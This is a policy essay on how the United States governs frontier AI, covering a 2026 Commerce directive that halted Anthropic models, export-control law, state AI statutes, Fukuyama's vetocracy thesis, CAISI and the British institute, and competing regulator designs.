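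The harder problem for Commerce is that nothing obviously leaves Anthropic's computers. A user abroad sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the deemed-export rule doesn't cover finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from them. Commerce might answer that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. The essay argues that if the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make a finished program an export, it is hard to see why it should make a chat with Fable one.

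A better argument for the government is that some of the models' answers might themselves count as exports. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some tools for cyberattacks are controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build one might qualify. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) raises this possibility and calls the legal framework plausible on its face. But this argument would justify controls only on particular answers, and Lutnick's letter covered entire models. To defend a ban that broad, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, a factual point the two sides disputed.

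The House had already passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access to controlled items, on January 12, 2026, and the bill then went to a Senate committee, according to Latham & Watkins. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought Commerce lacked this power. The bill is some evidence of that, but legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency may already have.

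On June 23, Legion LegalTech sued the government in Washington, asking a judge to set the directive aside. Legion, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, had built its product on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers working from Canada. In its complaint, quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". A week later Commerce lifted the controls, and Legion dropped the case. One of its lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said the suit had been about whether an agency can cut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

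The suit therefore ended without resolving Commerce's claim, and Commerce can make it again. Its next major rule on remote access, in effect since November 19, requires data centers to get a license for advanced chips if they supply significant computing power to companies based in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. That rule applies to the chips, which are plainly exportable goods, so it doesn't depend on treating a conversation with a model as an export.

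### State laws

State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025 and again in 2026. Most never pass, and those that do usually address narrower matters such as deepfakes or chatbots for children. Three laws have most influenced the national debate.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 1, 2026 |
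| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with the same revenue threshold | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Signed December 2025, starts January 1, 2027 |
| Colorado AI Act | Companies that make or use AI for decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess impacts | Replaced in May 2026 before it took effect |

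None of the three requires a license. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, and New York up to $3 million for a repeated one. These are small sums for companies with revenue above $500 million, so the laws work mainly by making safety plans public and letting officials hold companies to them.

Trump's December order did not stop the states. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act about a week later. By June 2026 Illinois had also passed an AI law, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University told Axios that the laws in the three states were a good first step.

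The federal challenge had more effect in Colorado, where the state's law already had little support. Governor Jared Polis had voiced reservations publicly when he signed it in 2024, and in 2025 the legislature postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the suit, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. In May the legislature replaced it with a narrower law, due to start in January 2027, that relies mostly on telling people when an automated system has helped make a decision about them. The lawsuit added pressure, but Colorado's politicians had already been looking for a way to rewrite the law for two years.

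SB 53 would be harder to attack on those grounds, since it concerns catastrophic risk and has no rules on discrimination. The Justice Department could argue instead that California is regulating commerce in other states. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in tight confinement, even though nearly all the farms affected were outside California.

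### Federalism as a block and as a way round

Fukuyama counts overlapping federal and state authority among the causes of blockage. In Oakland harbor, for example, either level of government could stop the dredging. Each additional government whose permission a project needs adds another veto. But a state can require a safety plan from an AI developer without the consent of Washington or any other state, so California and New York can each act alone. Having more governments therefore raises the chance that at least one will make such a rule.

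For frontier models, federalism has mostly been a way around the blockage in Congress. State laws also have effects in other states, because a safety framework that a developer publishes to comply with California law is available to everyone. OpenAI's proposal to build national rules from the state laws suggests that those laws have also made some companies more eager for a federal law.

But states have veto players too. In 2024 both chambers of California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to keep the ability to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 1047 meets the test for a blocked majority more clearly than any AI bill in Congress has, because majorities in both chambers voted for it and one identifiable person vetoed it. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which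 kept the transparency requirements and dropped most of the others. Tsebelis's theory would predict this, since legislators who know roughly what a governor will accept can write a bill that stays just within those limits.

Using state laws to bypass Congress also raises a democratic objection. About one in nine Americans live in California, and the rest have no vote for its legislature. If most of the country wanted lighter rules, a state law with national effects would let a minority decide for the majority, which would not cure vetocracy. States also have no power to run classified tests or control exports, and Congress could still override their laws.

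### The case for veto points

The June shutdown supports the case for checks and balances, because a government that can withdraw a product within hours can also do so for bad reasons, or for reasons nobody can examine. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) judges the directive by the old principles that people should know the rules in advance, be able to follow them, and face only officials with clear legal authority. The government should also treat like cases alike, yet Commerce sent no such letter to other developers whose models had comparable hacking skills.

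The administration's quarrel with Anthropic makes this problem worse. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right. No public evidence shows that the quarrel caused the directive, and allies of the administration deny it, but outsiders can't tell because the letter was secret and gave no reasons. Passing a law is slower, but it leaves a public text and a record of who voted for it.

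The reply is that deadlock in Congress pushes power toward this kind of action. When a danger appears that no statute covers, officials use whatever old law comes closest. Veto players then make the result hard to reverse. Congress could have reversed the directive against the president's wishes only by overriding his veto, and officials acted with the freedom Tsebelis expects in that situation.

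The courts were not much of a check either. Legion's case was a week old when the controls ended. In the Pentagon dispute, one federal judge found the supply-chain label unconstitutional. But a divided appeals court in Washington later sided with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*, and Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider. The shutdown ended through negotiation between the company and the officials who had ordered it.

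I think the reply is right about how the checks worked, but it lets the White House off too lightly.

The administration had asked Congress in March not to create a regulator, so it was partly responsible for the regulatory gap it then filled by letter. Congress had also given the president powers through the 2018 export law, which it wrote broadly enough for the Commerce Department to try this.

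Frazier, Ball, Rozenshtein and Anthropic, critics of the shutdown with very different politics, all ask Congress for a statute with a defined process. Ball's model is the law behind the FDA, which limits the reasons the agency may give for rejecting a drug, requires it to explain its decision in writing and lets the company appeal. Such a law would restrain a president only if it also limited the powers presidents already have. If Congress created a process for blocking a model but left the export law unchanged, a Commerce secretary could still bypass that process by sending a letter.

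## Whether American agencies could govern advanced AI

A bill can get past every veto point and still change very little. In 2022 Congress passed a law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years later nobody had settled which incidents count. State capacity is the ability of a government's agencies to carry out what politicians have decided. To carry out a law on frontier models, agencies would need people who can test the models, money for computing power, and legal authority that survives a lawsuit.

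### Autonomy and distrust

Agencies also need what Fukuyama calls bureaucratic autonomy, the freedom to use their own expert judgment within goals that elected politicians set. In his 2013 paper *What Is Governance?*, he argues that performance rises with autonomy up to a point, then falls. An agency that must follow a rule for every step performs badly, and so does one that sets its own goals, as the Japanese army did in the 1930s. The best level of autonomy depends on the staff. Competent officials do better with more discretion, while detailed rules do less harm where officials are corrupt or untrained.

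Fukuyama's main American example, in his 2014 Foreign Affairs essay, is the Forest Service. Gifford Pinchot, its first chief, hired trained foresters in the early 1900s and won enough independence from Congress to manage the forests on their advice. Later, Congress and the courts gave the service conflicting goals, including selling timber, fighting fires and protecting wildlife. Fukuyama thinks the service lost its independence and its quality.

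Because AI changes so fast, an agency governing it could quickly enter the spiral Fukuyama describes, in which distrust leads to detailed rules, the rules lead to poor performance, and poor performance deepens the distrust. California's SB 53, for example, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that threshold stays in force until legislators amend it, even if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing. An agency bound to a fixed threshold would miss those models, and its critics would cite the failure as proof of incompetence.

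The spiral is hard to test, though. American trust in government fell sharply during the Vietnam War and Watergate, for reasons that had little to do with regulators' performance. Americans may also distrust AI companies enough to want a regulator even if they distrust the government. Mukunda (2026), who teaches leadership at the Yale School of Management, argues that the industry has no long-term future without regulation because the public is hostile to AI. He wants companies to use their money and influence to support a "strong, expert, insulated regulator".

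### Fukuyama's writing on AI

Fukuyama opens his essay *Delegation and Destruction*, which RealClearBooks reposted in June 2025, by admitting that learning more about AI had made him take its dangers more seriously. He expects deepfakes to further weaken trust in institutions, which by his own theory would make a good regulator harder to build. He worries more about AI agents, systems that act on a person's behalf. In *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation*, he predicts that people will hand too much authority to machines. In a passage that a reader quoted on Persuasion, he argues that every organization has to delegate, but "there is no way of maximizing both agent autonomy and central control". He had described the same trade-off for bureaucracies, and Congress would face it with an AI agency.

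Fukuyama's October 2025 essay *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* questioned forecasts that AI would raise growth in rich countries from 2 or 3 percent a year to 10 percent or more. An engineer at a leading AI company had suggested that advanced AI could bring clean water to poor cities. Fukuyama replied that everyone already knows what a good water system looks like, but residents refuse to pay more, unionized workers fear for their jobs, business owners object to torn-up streets, and the finance minister has other priorities. The essay doesn't use the word "vetocracy" or propose a regulator, but the people in his example hold up a useful project much as the opponents of dredging did in Oakland. By the same reasoning, better advice on how to regulate AI won't help a government that cannot act on it.

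In 2026 Fukuyama published *We Need an AI Regulator* in Persuasion, followed in September by *Why I Changed My Mind About AI Risk*. One reader of the first essay replied that centralized licensing and emergency decisions could make democracies resemble the authoritarian states they compete with. The reader also asked whether a democracy can govern AI fast enough and still be accountable.

In an interview that autumn about the American state more generally, *Francis Fukuyama Reflects on His Career and the Challenges Facing Liberal Democracy* (Bauer, 2026), he said that the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq first made him think about how countries build states. Around 2016 he came to see that the American state, too, had less capacity than those of many other democracies. He said it had done much better when it built Hoover Dam and brought electricity to the upper South. Those were construction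 projects, however, and judging whether a private company's software is safe takes different skills. He also thinks the years after Trump may bring civil service reforms previously out of reach, which would matter for an agency that has to compete with AI companies for staff.

In November, Dalmia (2026) summed up vetocracy in *Liberal Democracy Will Revive Because There Is No Better Alternative* as what lets private interest groups stop the state from doing its job, and Fukuyama accepted the summary. They were discussing American government as a whole, not AI. This meaning is broader than Fukuyama's 2013 definition, which required a blocked majority. It would cover an AI law that passed easily but that companies then delayed with lawsuits.

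### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does much of the federal government's testing of AI models. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. By July 2026, according to Rasser, it had roughly 30 staff and had received about $30 million since 2024. It had nevertheless conducted more than 40 evaluations and had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release.

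In its September 2025 evaluation of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, for example, CAISI gave DeepSeek's models and several American ones the same tests of ability and security. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

CAISI receives about $12 million a year. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a properly equipped center would need about $84 million, which Rasser compares to the price of one F-35 fighter jet.

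CAISI also cannot compel a company to submit a model, and it cannot block a model's release. OpenAI's proposed federal framework would make CAISI's test mandatory, but a company could release its model whatever the result, and even if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology therefore argues that the requirement would constrain companies only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. Under a licensing law, a staff shortage would instead delay releases and cost companies money, because models would have to wait for a license.

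The government knows more about AI than CAISI's size suggests, because the National Security Agency and the national laboratories also have experts. But in June 2026 it had no established place for companies to send a warning. Amazon went to the Treasury secretary, who, Axios reported, was already close to the Mythos rollout because major banks planned to use the model.

### The British institute

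Britain has spent far more. In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government committed £100 million to a taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Rasser estimates CAISI's funding at roughly a tenth of what the British institute spends. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff and publishes its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

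British ministers built all this without an AI statute. They could move quickly because a government with a majority in the House of Commons controls both the budget and the organization of its departments. Britain's few veto points therefore helped it build capacity even while ministers put off a law on frontier models. But the institute depends on cooperation from companies and Washington, as its loss of access during the June shutdown showed.

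Earlier in 2026 the White House considered a review process similar to Britain's, according to a news report quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. A president can set up a testing office without Congress, as Biden did, but only Congress can fund it generously, and without a statute the office's purpose changes with each administration. Rasser reports that, for this reason, many people in AI safety consider CAISI too politicized to be a credible regulator.

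### Designs for a regulator

| Design | Who decides | Who pays | What could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory security review agency (Rasser) | Agency leaders with fixed terms | Congress | A filibuster, budget cuts, or failure to renew the agency |
| Industry-funded body | A private board under a federal supervisor | AI companies | Companies that refuse to join, or a lawsuit over private power |
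| Independent standards board | A panel of experts | Companies or Congress | Regulators who do not adopt its standards |
| Congressional commission or joint committee | Legislators or their appointees | Congress | The usual veto points, once it proposes a bill |

Rasser separates the power to evaluate a model from the power to act on the findings, and wants Congress to create both. The agency he proposes would have 30 days to review each model before release. If it received a credible warning of an acute threat, it would have 72 hours to check the claim. It could then order temporary measures, which would lapse unless it justified them in writing within 30 days. A narrow flaw might require only a patch, while a dangerous ability with weak safeguards would lead to restricted access. Rasser defends the 72-hour limit, even though developers spend months testing their own models, because the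 agency would only be checking one specific claim against results it already had.

He wants Congress to pay for the agency, so that companies don't fund their own regulator, and he wants the agency to expire unless Congress renews it. Both rules would keep it answerable to elected politicians, but the expiry date would make gridlock a threat to the agency. Congress normally has to pass a law to abolish an agency, whereas 41 senators could end this one by filibustering its renewal.

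An industry-funded body would avoid the yearly fight over money. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization, writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers and charges them fees. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggests that the AI industry and the administration could soon agree on a similar body for frontier models. *How to Design a Better AI Regulator* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, August 2026) discusses such a plan, which the White House was then reportedly reviewing.

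FINRA's power depends on the federal government, however. Federal law requires most brokers to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. Without a similar law, an AI company could leave the new body whenever it disliked a decision. The federal supervisor would also need its own experts to notice if the body became too lenient. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision, so a similar body for AI might not be able to act alone in an emergency.

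A standards board would write the tests and leave enforcement to another body. In American accounting, the private Financial Accounting Standards Board sets the rules, and the SEC makes public companies follow them. Experts could update a test without waiting for Congress, which would avoid outdated numbers in a statute. Just Security suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a new agency could enforce limits set in advance, with the power to pause a model's release. It compares this to the stress tests that regulators use on banks.

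A commission or joint committee would do more to help Congress reach a decision than to help agencies carry it out, since neither body would test models. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which operated from 1946 to 1977, had members from both chambers and could send nuclear bills directly to each, so fewer rival committees could hold up a bill. A temporary commission can prepare text for a must-pass bill. Congress put many proposals from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission into the defense bill that became law in January 2021.

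The quickest option requires no action from Congress. Kevin Frazier and Dean Ball have proposed a voluntary "kick the tires" scheme that would use CAISI, according to Lawfare. It would fit current law, which gives the executive branch no clear authority to require tests before release. But because the scheme would be voluntary, a company with something to hide could decline to take part.

### Capture and politicization

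Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. Noah (2026) supports regulation in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* but warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. Wheeler likewise argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that someone has to make sure the companies' decisions serve the public interest.

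Rasser replies that the present system is already captured, since a competitor's private report set off the June shutdown. He concludes that a statutory agency would carry "strictly less" risk. That goes too far, because a company that wins over a permanent agency may get rules that burden its smaller rivals for years, whereas persuading a cabinet secretary may get it one favorable decision.

His specific safeguards are more convincing. They include public findings, staggered terms, limits on moving between the agency and industry, and several competing outside evaluators. But competition could make the evaluators more lenient if developers chose and paid them. Before 2008, credit-rating agencies competed for banks' business and gave high ratings to bad mortgage securities.

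The Cato Institute (2026) worries more about politicians controlling AI than about companies controlling it. It expects an AI version of the Food and Drug Administration to punish companies the government dislikes, and considers retaliation a particular risk because AI can produce expressive content. Fukuyama has a related worry about government in general. In Dalmia's summary of his view, officials' tendency to favor friends and family never disappears and has been reasserting itself under Trump.

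The June shutdown is evidence for Cato's fear, but it happened without an FDA for AI. A statute could make favoritism harder to hide by requiring the same tests for every developer and written reasons for every order, though it would not stop a president from appointing a loyalist to run the agency.

### What the courts allow

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old rule that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means. If an AI statute covered "frontier models" without defining them, a court would make the final decision about which models count. Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to set a threshold and update it every year. Legislators who disagree have often left such questions vague so that a bill could pass. That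 compromise is riskier after *Loper Bright*, because neither side knows how a judge will interpret the vague language.

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. Rasser calls the doctrine central to the Court's February 2026 decision against Trump's emergency tariffs, and Legion LegalTech invoked it against the June shutdown. Rasser thinks that if courts apply it to AI, only a clear statute will give a federal review system a lasting legal basis.

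Fixed terms for an agency's leaders are less secure legally. In 1935 the Court let Congress protect members of the FTC from dismissal without good cause. In 2020 it refused the same protection to the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, so the sole head of an AI agency would be unlikely to get it. Members of a commission seemed better protected until March 2025, when Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, without alleging misconduct. That September the Court let him keep her out of office while it considered *Trump v. Slaughter*, and agreed to decide whether to overrule the 1935 precedent. In an earlier order, the Court had distinguished the Federal Reserve because of its unusual structure and history, which a new AI commission would not share.

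An AI law should therefore not rely on fixed terms to protect a regulator from the president. A commissioner who could be fired over an unwelcome finding would have a reason to soften it. Written reasons, deadlines and appeals to a judge offer more durable protection, because they restrict what the agency can do no matter who runs it. But Fukuyama blames this kind of procedure for weak agencies. In Oakland, lawsuits made the EPA passive, and an AI agency that expected a lawsuit over every finding might become just as passive.
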